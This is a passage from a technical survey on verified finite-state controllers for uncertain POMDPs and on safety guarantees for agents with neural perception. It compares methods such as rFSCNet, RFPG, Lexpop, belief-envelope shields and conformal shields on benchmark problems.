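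0 and 1 might end up in the same cluster if the controller has only two nodes. If 1 is the representative, the robot enters after any "clear" and never turns back. If 0 is the representative, it never enters. Either way, it succeeds only half the time. Checking the controller reveals this loss, but simulating the network would not. The verified value applies only to the controller, so the robot must run the controller rather than the network it came from.

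The quantised bottleneck is another way to group memories. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) introduced it to make networks easier to understand. This small extra network compresses the memory into B numbers, rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and reconstructs the original memory from the result, so the controller has at most 3ᴮ nodes. In the Atari game Pong, a perfect policy needed only three nodes.

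*Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) combined recurrent networks with model checking for ordinary POMDPs, but used a hand-designed memory structure for the controller. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) extracted the memory structure from the network with a quantised bottleneck. If the resulting controller fails the check, the 2020 method collects the pairs of state and memory node that are critical for the failure and measures how random the controller's choices are there. Nearly uniform choices suggest that the network has not learned what to do, so the method trains it on new runs that start in those states. Otherwise, it allows the controller more memory nodes.

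In one example, three states look identical, and a one-node controller that always goes up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. Because its choices are deterministic, the program adds a second node, and the new controller meets the requirement of 0.9.

Automatic extraction helped most in larger problems. On a grid with 625 states, the extracted controller had an expected cost of 35.32, compared with 531.05 for the earlier hand-designed structure, while two conventional solvers ran out of memory or time. Carr and colleagues' results don't always support their claim that their policies are within 2% of the optimum. In a maze with 23 states, their controller's cost was 13.29, about 10% above the 12.04 that one of the conventional solvers achieved.

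### Training on the worst model in an interval set

Galesloot and colleagues extended this approach to interval POMDPs. Their algorithm, rFSCNet, starts with probabilities near the middle of their intervals and runs for up to 50 rounds:

1. Compute an approximate policy for the current model. One option, QMDP, solves the problem as if the agent could see the state and then weights the resulting action values by the belief.
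2. Simulate this policy in 256 runs of up to 200 steps, and record its choices.
3. Train the recurrent network to make the same choices from the history alone.
4. Extract a controller by clustering the network's memories.
5. Compute the controller's robust value by robust value iteration, and save the controller if it is the best so far.
6. Choose the next model to train on.

The check allows nature to use different probabilities in different memory nodes, but a training model needs one distribution for each state and action. The last step therefore uses a linear program to choose the distribution with the highest expected future cost, summed over all nodes.

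The corridor controller that looks until two readings agree shows how this works. Suppose the corridor is clear and the cost is the number of looks. Raising the accuracy of a look by 0.1 changes the expected number of further looks by −0.065 if the robot has no reading yet, by −0.1 if its one reading was correct, and by +0.1 if that reading was wrong. If it has one reading of each kind, the accuracy has no effect because the next look is the last. These changes sum to a negative number, so the linear program returns the lowest accuracy, 0.75, which is indeed the worst fixed value.

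The linear program weights every node equally, even those the controller rarely uses, so it can miss the worst model in other problems. This can make training less effective but does not affect the guarantee, which comes from the check in step 5. That check merges the controller's random choices with nature's, so the guarantee is somewhat more conservative than necessary.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the algorithm on an aircraft problem and three grid problems, in which an agent has to avoid patrols, evade a pursuer or intercept another robot. Each step adds 1 to the cost, and a crash or other bad state adds another 100. The table shows the median worst-case cost over 20 runs with different random seeds.

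| Problem | States | If the state were visible | rFSCNet, clustering | rFSCNet, bottleneck | Fixed middle model, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 94.24 | 103.30 | 102.95 | 105.91 |
| Avoid | 10,225 | 18.05 | 18.51 | 20.19 | 18.83 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 31.19 | 37.61 | 37.96 | 36.64 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 16.99 | 56.20 | 79.71 | 110.47 |

The third column is a lower bound on the cost of any controller. The clustered controllers are within 3% of this bound on Avoid and within 10% on Aircraft, but on Intercept the cost is more than three times the bound. QMDP may be part of the reason. It assumes the agent will see the state after its next action, so it assigns no value to actions that only gather information, but the agent in Intercept has to find the other robot before meeting it.

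The last two columns use the same extraction method but different training models. Training on worst-case models helped on Aircraft and Intercept, but training only on the middle of the intervals did better on Avoid and Evade. Training on fixed models is risky, though. On Avoid, training on the upper ends of the intervals worked slightly better than rFSCNet, while training on the lower ends or on random models worked very badly.

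On Intercept, how the controller is extracted from the network matters as much as how the network is trained. Switching from the bottleneck to clustering reduced the median cost from 79.71 to 56.20. Galesloot and colleagues found that the bottleneck's reconstruction error grew as the network improved, perhaps because a better-trained network uses more of its memory space. Training the network and bottleneck together failed on two of the four problems.

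Intercept was the one problem on which sequential convex programming with three memory nodes beat the median rFSCNet run. On Evade, the two were almost level, at 37.97 and 37.61. With nine nodes, the convex method was worse on all four problems. With three nodes, it was also faster. It took about 19 minutes on the aircraft problem, while the slowest version of rFSCNet took almost three hours, most of it on robust evaluation. (The first figure leaves out some of the processor time, because that solver ran on several cores.)

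Since results vary between random seeds, a designer can run the algorithm several times and keep the controller with the best verified value. The best of the 20 Intercept runs had a cost of 34.95. The verified cost is a bound for each controller, so choosing the lowest does not favour lucky estimates, as choosing the best of many simulated estimates would tend to do.

### Small steps on the worst of many models

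A hidden-model POMDP is essentially a multi-environment POMDP, a finite list of models, under another name. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* presents an algorithm, RFPG, for lists that are far too long for the exact and point-based belief methods. It needs no neural network, because it directly adjusts the probabilities in a finite-state controller:

1. Choose the number of memory nodes by solving a small sample of the models with an existing solver.
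2. Start with a random controller.
3. Find the model in which the controller does worst, and save the controller if its robust value is the best so far.
4. Take ten gradient steps that improve the controller in that model, then return to step 3 until time runs out.

The robust value has no gradient at points where the worst model changes, so RFPG follows a subgradient, the gradient for the current worst model.

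In the crossed-wires example, suppose the robot trusts its reading with probability x. It succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8x if the wires are right and 0.9 − 0.8x if they are crossed. At x = 0.6, crossed wires are the worse case, with a value of 0.42 and a slope of −0.8. A step of 0.2 times the slope lowers x to 0.44. Correct wires are now the worse case, with a value of 0.452, and the next step returns x to 0.6. The value falls back to 0.42, and the search keeps jumping over the optimum at x = 0.5. Smaller steps bring it closer. RFPG's robust value can also fall from one step to the next, so the program saves the best controller it has found.

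Checking each of 100,000 models to find the worst one would take too long, so RFPG groups models in which an action has the same effect. For example, a small grid with one obstacle in any of three positions gives three models. Moving from the first cell has the same effect in all three, so one version of that action is enough. A move that hits the obstacle in only one model needs two versions.

Once the controller is fixed, choosing one of these versions in each state gives an MDP. The worst value of this MDP bounds the controller's value under every version, but it may come from using different versions in different states. PAYNT, a program that searches large families of Markov chains, finds the worst value that a single version can produce. This value is exact if the model stays fixed, unlike the conservative bound for interval sets.

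The guarantee covers only the models on the list. For example, at accuracy p the corridor controller needs 2 + 2p(1 − p) looks on average. This is 2.48 when p is 0.4 or 0.6 but 2.5 when p is 0.5, so a list containing only 0.4 and 0.6 would miss the worst case.

The experiments compared RFPG with two solvers for ordinary POMDPs: SAYNT, which searches over beliefs and controllers, and standard gradient ascent. Each solver either handled models one at a time or planned for a random choice among them. The full lists were too long for these solvers, so they trained on ten models from each, and RFPG was also run on the same ten. Each method had an hour. The table gives robust values on the full list relative to RFPG trained on the full list, so a value below 1 is worse than that baseline.

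| Problem | Models | States | Best ordinary solver, 10 models | RFPG, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 | 81 | 299 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | about 4,000 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | about 13,000 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 | about 12,000 | 380 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management | about 131,000 | 737 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

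On the three longest lists, RFPG did better with all the models than with ten. In the power-management problem, it also generalised from ten models much better than the ordinary solvers did. It had no such advantage on the shorter lists. The Avoid results varied so much between samples that the differences there mean little.

Selecting the worst model for training matters most when the list of models is long. A version trained on randomly chosen models did almost as well on the network problem, but its value fluctuated widely and stayed much lower on power management. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), written by one of the researchers, adds that two memory nodes are enough for near-optimal behaviour in a simple grid where the position of a rock is unknown.

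### Deep reinforcement learning

Each of RFPG's gradient steps involves every state of the current model, which is slow when there are many states. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training a recurrent network on simulated runs. Their method, Lexpop, uses proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Lexpop then extracts a controller from the network, and the model checker Storm evaluates it.

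For a hidden-model POMDP, Lexpop repeats the process. After each round, PAYNT finds the worst model for the extracted controller, and Lexpop adds it to its training collection. Once the collection is large, about 60% of the simulators run the newest model, 24% run the one before, and the rest run older ones. This focuses training on the most recent worst case without the network forgetting earlier ones.

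The network can train on a different objective from the original specification. In problems about reaching a target, Lexpop gives it a reward of 40 for success. Training without discounting was unstable, so Lexpop discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, which halves the value of a target reached after 138 steps. It also cuts off runs after about 600 steps. These changes could bias the network towards quick solutions, but the check uses the original undiscounted specification, so the reported value is still correct.

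Hudák and colleagues use two extraction methods that need only examples of the network's behaviour. One of them, Alergia, is an algorithm for learning automata. It arranges the sampled histories in a tree and merges branches if the network's later choices don't differ significantly between them. If a finite controller can reproduce the network's behaviour, Alergia finds it with enough data. But the user cannot easily control the number of nodes in the controller, and larger controllers took up to six times as long to verify.

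The other method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first. The second network's memory is one of a fixed number of nodes. During training, it instead uses a soft mixture of nodes so that gradients can pass through, and the mixture gradually approaches a single node. SIG lets the user set the maximum number of nodes and allows random memory updates, but it has no convergence guarantee.

Lexpop and SAYNT each had about half an hour for each problem with known probabilities. The table shows SAYNT's verified value, the network's average value in simulation and the verified value of the SIG controller, which always had three nodes. Higher values are better, and the last three rows show probabilities of success.

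| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network, simulated | SIG controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rock sampling | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Network | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Lexpop did clearly better on the large problems, where SAYNT relied mainly on an early policy without memory. On rock sampling, the network was worse than SAYNT's controller, so better extraction could not have closed the gap. The extracted controllers lost little performance on the other problems. Three nodes were enough, which suggests that these problems need little memory, perhaps because each observation already contains a lot of information. Evade, for example, has 158,000 different observations.

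Against RFPG, each method had an hour per problem. The values are averages over ten runs that leave out the best and worst quarter.

| Problem | States | Models | RFPG | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 294.68 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −163.15 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
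| Avoid, large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

RFPG was better on the two models with fewer than 400 states, and Lexpop on the larger ones, although the difference on the smaller Avoid problem was not statistically significant. The gaps were largest in the drone and moving-obstacles problems, where Hudák and colleagues had to limit RFPG to one memory node because it could not finish its first round with more. These results show that RFPG's gradient calculation does not scale to such models, but leave open how good its controllers would be with more memory and time. The comparison also leaves out power management, the problem with the longest list in RFPG's own tests.

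Extracting a controller from a network loses more performance when the controller has to work in many models, because its memory must hold information about both the hidden state and the true model. On the large Avoid problem, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues retrained the imitating network with continuous memory instead of a fixed number of nodes, it matched the original network. The limited memory therefore caused the gap, rather than poor imitation.

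### What the check leaves open

The check shows how good a controller is, but not whether a better one exists. Pessimistic iterative planning would converge to a local optimum if every new controller improved on the last and the selected model were always the true worst case, but neither condition is certain to hold for rFSCNet. RFPG can also stop at a local optimum, and Lexpop has no optimality guarantee. The bound computed as if the state were visible can help, as it did on Avoid, but a large gap like the one on Intercept is little evidence either way.

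CPLUS, a related method for ordinary POMDPs from *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), has a stronger guarantee. It learns a finite-state controller from the choices of a planner that samples possible futures, then model-checks the controller against a safety requirement. CPLUS provably terminates with a correct controller if the planner's winning policy needs only finite memory. The proof assumes the probabilities are known exactly, and a designer may not know beforehand whether the planner has such a policy.

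Learning makes the memory size easier to choose, since rFSCNet is not very sensitive to it, but the choice still has to be made. In RFPG, the memory size must be set before training, based on a sample of models that may leave out those that need the most memory. Lexpop's SIG method allowed three nodes for small problems and ten for large ones, limits chosen through experiments. A higher limit preserves more of the network's behaviour but makes the check slower.

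Evaluation can therefore become the bottleneck even when learning is fast. In experiments, RFPG took ten gradient steps between evaluations to keep evaluation below 75% of the computing time. Poor controllers can be especially slow to evaluate. In the Avoid problem, poor random starting controllers took so long to evaluate that they delayed RFPG's first improvements.

All three methods also need an explicit model. Lexpop's network can learn from a simulator alone, but its checker needs every state and transition, and each transition's probability in every model on the list. rFSCNet's checker needs the same information, with intervals in place of exact probabilities. An engineer whose system has continuous positions and speeds must first divide them into a finite number of states, and the guarantee then applies to that simplified model.

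## What can be guaranteed for an agent that sees through a neural network?

Engineers cannot look up the accuracy of a robot's camera and neural network in a data sheet, because the network's output depends on lighting, weather and many other details of the scene that nobody can model exactly. They can still apply the theory of uncertain POMDPs by treating the camera and the network as one unreliable sensor and measuring how often it errs in each state. This avoids analysing the network itself, but the guarantees hold only if the measurements also describe the conditions in which the robot works.

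### From images to a table

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps guide aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the distance into five ranges and the angle into three. The model has 16 states, one for each of the 15 combinations and one for leaving the permitted area.

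To describe the network's errors, an engineer collects images from each true state and counts the network's outputs. The share of images from state s that produce output z estimates O(s, z), the observation probability in the POMDP. The table of these estimates replaces the images, so the model's size depends on the number of states and outputs, not on the size of the network.

As with other estimated probabilities, the engineer puts an interval around each entry. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from the exact binomial distribution. If the network is right for 95 of 100 images, the 95% interval is about [0.887, 0.984]. The chance of 95 or more correct outputs would be 2.5% if the true accuracy were 0.887, and the chance of 95 or fewer would be 2.5% if it were 0.984. Hoeffding's inequality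 would give a wider interval, [0.814, 1]. An output that never occurs in 100 images gets the interval [0, 0.036], so it remains possible in the model.

All the intervals have to be right at the same time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them misses its true value is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. A table with 16 states and 16 outputs has 256 entries, so for 95% confidence overall, each interval may miss with a probability of at most 0.05/256 ≈ 0.0002. This widens the interval in the example to about [0.818, 0.996]. (Scarbro and Mangal used a level of 0.05 in their experiments but do not say whether it applies to the whole table. If it applies to each entry, the union bound guarantees nothing for 256 entries.)

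Because each state has its own row, the table stays valid when a new controller visits the states in different proportions, but not when the images change. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. In dark images of an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network got both position and heading right 499 times, but 621 times it got the position right and classified the heading as turned to one side.

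Collecting more bright images would not reveal this problem, because it would only narrow the intervals around values that are wrong in the dark. A Clopper–Pearson interval accounts only for sampling error, although Scarbro and Mangal present the intervals as protection against changes in deployment. An engineer who expects different images has to measure those too, or widen the intervals by a margin. The amount of drift a fixed controller can tolerate is one guide to choosing that margin.

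### A shield for sets of beliefs

A shield is a filter that runs alongside the controller and blocks actions that might violate a safety requirement, so the controller can be another, unverified neural network. Scarbro and Mangal start from a shield for an agent that sees the true state. This shield has a set C of safe states and allows an action in state s if the next state is in C with probability at least γ. This check requires exact transition probabilities, so only the observation probabilities are uncertain.

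The real agent has to act on beliefs about the state. For a given belief, an action's score is the total probability of the states in which the original shield would allow it. The new shield allows the action only if its score is at least a threshold β under every belief consistent with the history.

Computing this set of beliefs exactly is impractical. Each new output has a different unknown probability in each state, and the worst case may combine any corner of the old set with any choice of interval endpoints, one for each state. With 16 states, there are up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 choices for each corner, and the number of combinations multiplies at every step. Dividing by the total probability, as Bayes' rule requires, can also make a convex set nonconvex.

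Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep a larger but simpler set, the belief envelope, which consists of a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After an action and an output z, they update it as follows:

1. Compute the distribution y over the states after the action. It depends linearly on the old belief.
2. Multiply each y(s) by the unknown probability w(s) = O(s, z) to get a weight u(s). A linear program cannot contain this product, so four linear inequalities replace it. They are known as the McCormick relaxation and hold for every possible product in the given ranges.
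3. Divide the weights by their sum. The Charnes–Cooper transformation rescales all variables so that the sum becomes a constant, which makes the ratio linear without changing the optimum.
4. Solve one linear program for the lowest possible probability of each state and another for the highest. The results are the new bounds.

For example, suppose y(s) lies in [0.4, 0.6] and w(s) in [0.7, 0.9]. At y(s) = 0.5 and w(s) = 0.8, the true product is 0.40, and the inequalities allow any u(s) from 0.39 to 0.41. Unlike the tangent planes in sequential convex programming, these inequalities never exclude the true value, so the envelope always contains every possible belief. For each action, one more linear program finds the action's lowest score in the envelope. The shield may block an action unnecessarily because the envelope is larger than the set of possible beliefs, but it never admits an action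 whose score could be below β.

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states and an action that leaves the state unchanged. The belief in state 1 lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The network produces the output z with a probability in [0.7, 0.9] in state 1 and in [0.2, 0.4] in state 2. After this output, the lowest possible belief in state 1 is

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.538

and the highest is

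0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) ≈ 0.871

An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore has a score of 0.538, and a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it. A filter that used the midpoint of each interval would compute a belief of 0.727 and allow the action.

If the network produces z a second time, the bounds rise to 0.671 and 0.968, and the shield admits the action. The higher bounds assume that the second output is new evidence. If the camera has hardly moved, the second image may look almost the same as the first, and the network will repeat its output whether or not it was right. The belief should then stay between 0.538 and 0.871, so the shield admits the action too early.

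The shield lets the observation probabilities change at every step, but this does not solve the problem. Once the network has produced z, the probability that it produces z again is close to 1 in both states, which is outside both intervals. If the errors have a lasting cause, such as darkness or a dirty lens, the modeller can include that cause in the hidden state and measure a separate row of the table for each condition. If the errors persist without a known cause, the engineer could space the readings further apart or let the shield count a run of similar images as one reading.

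### What the shield guarantees

With confidence λ, the table's intervals contain all the true probabilities. If they do, and the agent starts in C and takes only actions that the shield admits, it stays in C for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ

The proof multiplies the per-step probabilities. At each step, the original shield would allow the action with probability at least β, and an allowed action keeps the agent in C with probability at least γ. The confidence λ refers to the data the engineer used to build the table, and the safety probability refers to the runs that follow.

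The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With γ = 1 and 20 steps, it is about 0.36 for β = 0.95 and 0.12 for β = 0.90. To guarantee 90% safety over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.995. At that threshold, the shield would block most actions unless the network were extremely accurate.

Errors in the assumed dynamics lower the bound further. In all four of Scarbro and Mangal's test problems, γ is 1 because the shield allows only actions that cannot lead out of the safe set in the finite model. A real aircraft moves continuously, so two positions in the same state may lead to different next states. Scarbro and Mangal suggest including this error in γ, using bounds from other methods, but leave the details to future work. An error of 1% per step would reduce the 20-step guarantee from 0.36 to 0.29.

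The guarantee also does not cover what the agent should do if the shield blocks every action. Scarbro and Mangal end such a run and record it as stuck. A slow robot may be able to stop safely, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback action, and the engineer would have to show separately that this action is safe.

### How the shield performs

Scarbro and Mangal compare the envelope with four simpler shields. One uses only the latest output. Another tracks a single belief, using point estimates of the observation probabilities. A third, based on sampling, tracks up to 500 possible beliefs, so it may miss the worst one. The fourth, the support-based shield that Carr and colleagues developed in 2023, tracks which states are possible but not how likely they are.

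The test problems differ mainly in how much an output reveals about the state. TaxiNet has 16 outputs for 16 states, but the network often mistakes one state for another. Obstacle, which puts a robot on a grid, has three outputs for 50 states. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has 82 outputs for 82 states. Refuel has 29 outputs for 344 states, and the outputs do not show whether the vehicle is about to crash or run out of fuel.

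In each run, a trained network chose the actions. If the shield blocked an action, a random admissible one replaced it. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, out of 200 runs. For each shield with a threshold, it shows the results for the value of β that produced the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
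| Latest output only | 8.5 failed, 91.5 stuck | 1 failed, 99 stuck | 1.5 failed, 0 stuck | 0 failed, 97.5 stuck |
| Support-based | 9 failed, 91 stuck | 1 failed, 99 stuck | 1.5 failed, 0 stuck | not feasible |
| Single belief | 35.5 failed, 15.5 stuck | 16 failed, 52.5 stuck | 1.5 failed, 0 stuck | 0 failed, 84 stuck |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 failed, 26.5 stuck | 8.5 failed, 86 stuck | 0.5 failed, 0 stuck | 0 failed, 100 stuck |
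| Envelope | 25.5 failed, 21.5 stuck | 5.5 failed, 80.5 stuck | not feasible | not feasible |

The first two shields have few failures on TaxiNet and Obstacle because they stop nearly every run. The support-based shield treats a state with a probability of 0.0001 like one with a probability of 0.49. On TaxiNet, the network can give almost any output in many states that need different actions, so this shield finds no set of possible states from which it can guarantee safety. On CartPole, one output nearly reveals the state, and all the shields that can run do equally well.

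The envelope fails less often than the single belief but also completes fewer runs safely. If the designer chooses β to maximise safe completions, the single belief completes 63% of TaxiNet runs and the envelope 53%. On Obstacle, the figures are 42% and 31%. On Refuel, looking only at the latest output completes the most runs safely, at 97%, with 3% failing.

The evidence for fewer failures on TaxiNet is not strong. The 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate overlap, at 20% to 32% for the envelope and 29% to 43% for the single belief, and choosing the best of nine thresholds on the same runs favours lucky results. When β rose from 0.90 to 0.95, the envelope's failure rate rose from 25.5% to 34%, although a stricter threshold should make the shield more cautious. In a separate experiment with different interval widths, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the envelope and 29.5% for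 the single belief, but the single belief completed 70% of its runs safely, compared with 53.5% for the envelope.

These simulations drew their observation probabilities from within the intervals, so they tested the shields only when the table is right. When Scarbro and Mangal searched for a particularly harmful fixed table, the envelope's failure rate rose to 27% on TaxiNet and 7.5% on Obstacle. But the search judged each candidate by five runs, and some shields failed less often with the table it found than with random tables, so there may be much worse tables.

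The envelope's looseness explains some of the stuck runs. On TaxiNet, an action's score in the envelope was on average 0.048 lower than the lowest score among the sampled beliefs. The difference was 0.063 when the sampler kept one table for a whole run, so allowing the probabilities to change accounts for a fairly small part of the gap. The rest comes from the linear approximation, the simple shape of the envelope and beliefs that the sampler missed.

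On TaxiNet, one decision takes 83 milliseconds with the envelope, 21 with sampled beliefs and 0.009 with a single belief. The envelope therefore allows about 12 decisions per second on TaxiNet, which has 16 states, but it is too slow for CartPole, which has 82.

### Conformal shields

Conformal prediction is another way to handle perception errors. The network outputs a set of possible states, and a calibration procedure makes the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with their envelope on a simulated version of TaxiNet. At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At 95% confidence, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs.

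The conformal shield ignores the history, which may explain why it either blocks nearly everything or fails often. Its guarantee holds on average over all images and assumes that the calibration images and later images are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same distribution. A new controller that visits difficult states more often can break this assumption. The comparison did not test this effect.

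Adaptive conformal prediction widens its prediction sets after errors. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a robot that moves among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will go, and the last 30 prediction errors determine the radius of a region around the predicted position. In one example with a permitted error rate of 5%, the radius is 0.736 grid units for a prediction one step ahead and 1.329 for two steps. The shield keeps every state the robot might be in outside these regions.

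This method can react to changes that a fixed table would miss, but only after the predictions have started to fail. It guarantees an average probability of keeping a safe distance over a long time, so errors could still cluster at a dangerous moment. Sheng and colleagues also assume that the robot knows the pedestrians' current positions exactly, so the uncertainty is in the prediction, not in what the robot sees.

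### Will the car brake in time?

An engineer who has already chosen a controller can model-check the whole system before deployment, as with any finite-state controller.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for an emergency braking system. As a car approaches a stationary obstacle, the object detector YOLO11 reports whether it detects the obstacle. If it does, the controller brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on distance and speed. If not, the car does not brake. The car must stay more than five metres from the obstacle.

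The probability of detection changes with distance, so Cleaveland and colleagues divide the distance into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each. The interval covers the average probability in the bin, but the true probability may be lower at some distances within it. In their first experiment, which simulates the detector with a known formula, the probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.50 at 35 metres. They therefore fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, measure how much it changes within each bin, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends. Wider bins contain more data, which narrows the original interval, but they also need a larger extension.

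They combine these intervals with a model of the car that includes every possible movement from each state, and use PRISM to compute bounds on the probability of avoiding a crash. If the intervals contain all the true detection probabilities, the bounds contain the true result.

They ran a realistic test in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second, they collected 181,000 detector outputs. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times. The 95% confidence interval for the crash probability is [0.62, 0.70]. Their bounds were consistent with this interval for every bin width. Without the extension, the bounds were right only for narrow bins, and a model with point estimates was never right. Confidence intervals from the fitted curve alone failed for narrow bins.

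The guarantee depends on the assumption that the fitted curve changes at least as much within a bin as the true probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this was largely true in their experiments and leave a theoretical study of the assumption to future work. If the detector suddenly fails at one distance, for example because of a reflection, a smooth curve may not show the drop.

Correlated errors can make this method's confidence intervals too narrow. The Clopper–Pearson interval assumes independent trials, but each run produces about 360 outputs, and consecutive images look much alike. In a five-metre bin with about nine images from each of the 500 runs, the interval would be about three times too narrow if all the images from a run gave the same output.

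The model also assumes that each detection is independent of the last. Suppose the detector detects an obstacle in half of all images. If its errors are independent, the probability that it misses the obstacle five times in a row is about 3%. If it either always detects a particular obstacle or never does, the probability is 50%. The average detection rate is the same in both cases, so widening the intervals around that rate is a poor way to account for the difference. The bounds held in CARLA, where each run had its own sequence of similar images, but the experiment used only one type of obstacle, a red Toyota Prius.

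### Changing light and unknown routes

Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each lighting condition, because a single table for bright and dark images would treat the light as changing at random from one moment to the next. They divide the journey into scenarios of 20 steps with constant light, so the model also accounts for errors that persist because the light does not change.

For each scenario and starting state, they use PRISM to compute the probability of leaving the permitted area and the distribution over the remaining states at the end. Each scenario has a vector b of error probabilities and a matrix A of transition probabilities between non-error states. Two scenarios in a row have the error vector b₁ + A₁b₂ and the matrix A₁A₂, so a long journey can be analysed by multiplying small matrices. A linear program then finds the worst starting distribution that meets given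 conditions. The table shows the results for an aircraft that has a probability of at least 0.9 of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Worst-case probability of leaving the permitted area |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| One table for both | One table for both | 0.307 |

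The combined table makes the risk in bright light look ten times as high as it is and hides how dangerous darkness is.

If the order of conditions is unknown, the engineer can look for a requirement on the distribution over states that holds again after every scenario, as long as no error has occurred. If each scenario that starts from such a distribution fails with probability at most ε, then the probability of at least one failure in k scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet with any mixture of bright and dark periods, Watson and colleagues found such a requirement with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% after two periods and 84% after five. With bright periods only and a stricter requirement at the start, ε is 0.01, and the bound after ten periods is just under 10%.

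Their other example is a simulated race car that senses the track with a laser scanner. From a good starting position, its worst-case error probability is 0.069 on a loop of four right turns but 0.338 on a loop of four left turns, so a designer would know to improve its left turns first. For tracks that combine left turns, right turns and straight segments in any order, ε is 0.74. It falls to 0.13 when left turns are excluded.

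Unlike the other methods, this one uses point estimates, so its results do not account for sampling error. An engineer could put intervals around the table entries, but would then have to compute the worst case for each scenario instead of a single matrix. Watson and colleagues assume that the network's outputs depend only on the lighting condition and the coarse state. They leave gradual changes, such as dusk, and differences within a state to future work. Because the models are so simplified, they warn against taking the high error probabilities literally.

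### Does the table still fit a new environment?

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a test for engineers who have verified a system in one environment and want to use it in another. They build an interval model from data, verify it with PRISM, and then collect new data to estimate how likely the new observation probabilities are to lie within the old intervals.

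The test uses Bayesian statistics. It starts with all possible values of the probabilities equally likely, then uses the new counts to give more weight to the values that explain them best. In the earlier example, 95 correct outputs out of 100 gave the interval [0.887, 0.984]. If the network is again right for 95 of 100 images in the new environment, the probability that its new accuracy lies in this interval is about 97%. If it is right for only 80, the probability is below 1%. The engineer therefore gets a degree of confidence in the old guarantee instead of a pass or fail.

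Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the far corner, the verified probability of success was at least 0.69, although the agent succeeded in all the simulated runs. When they repeated the test in the original environment, the confidence scores were between 0.65 and 0.78. When they shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence score was always zero.

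The separation is clear, but it leaves out the difficult cases. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not tell from the results whether the old model still applied. An engineer would probably not need a statistical test to notice a shift that halves the success rate.

The score also does not show whether the guarantee carries over, which requires the new probabilities to lie within the intervals in all tiles at once. The score is the median over all tiles, so nearly half of them could fit badly without lowering it much. The median was chosen because tiles with little new data would otherwise dominate. If each of the 576 tiles independently had a 0.78 probability of fitting, the probability that all fit would be practically zero.

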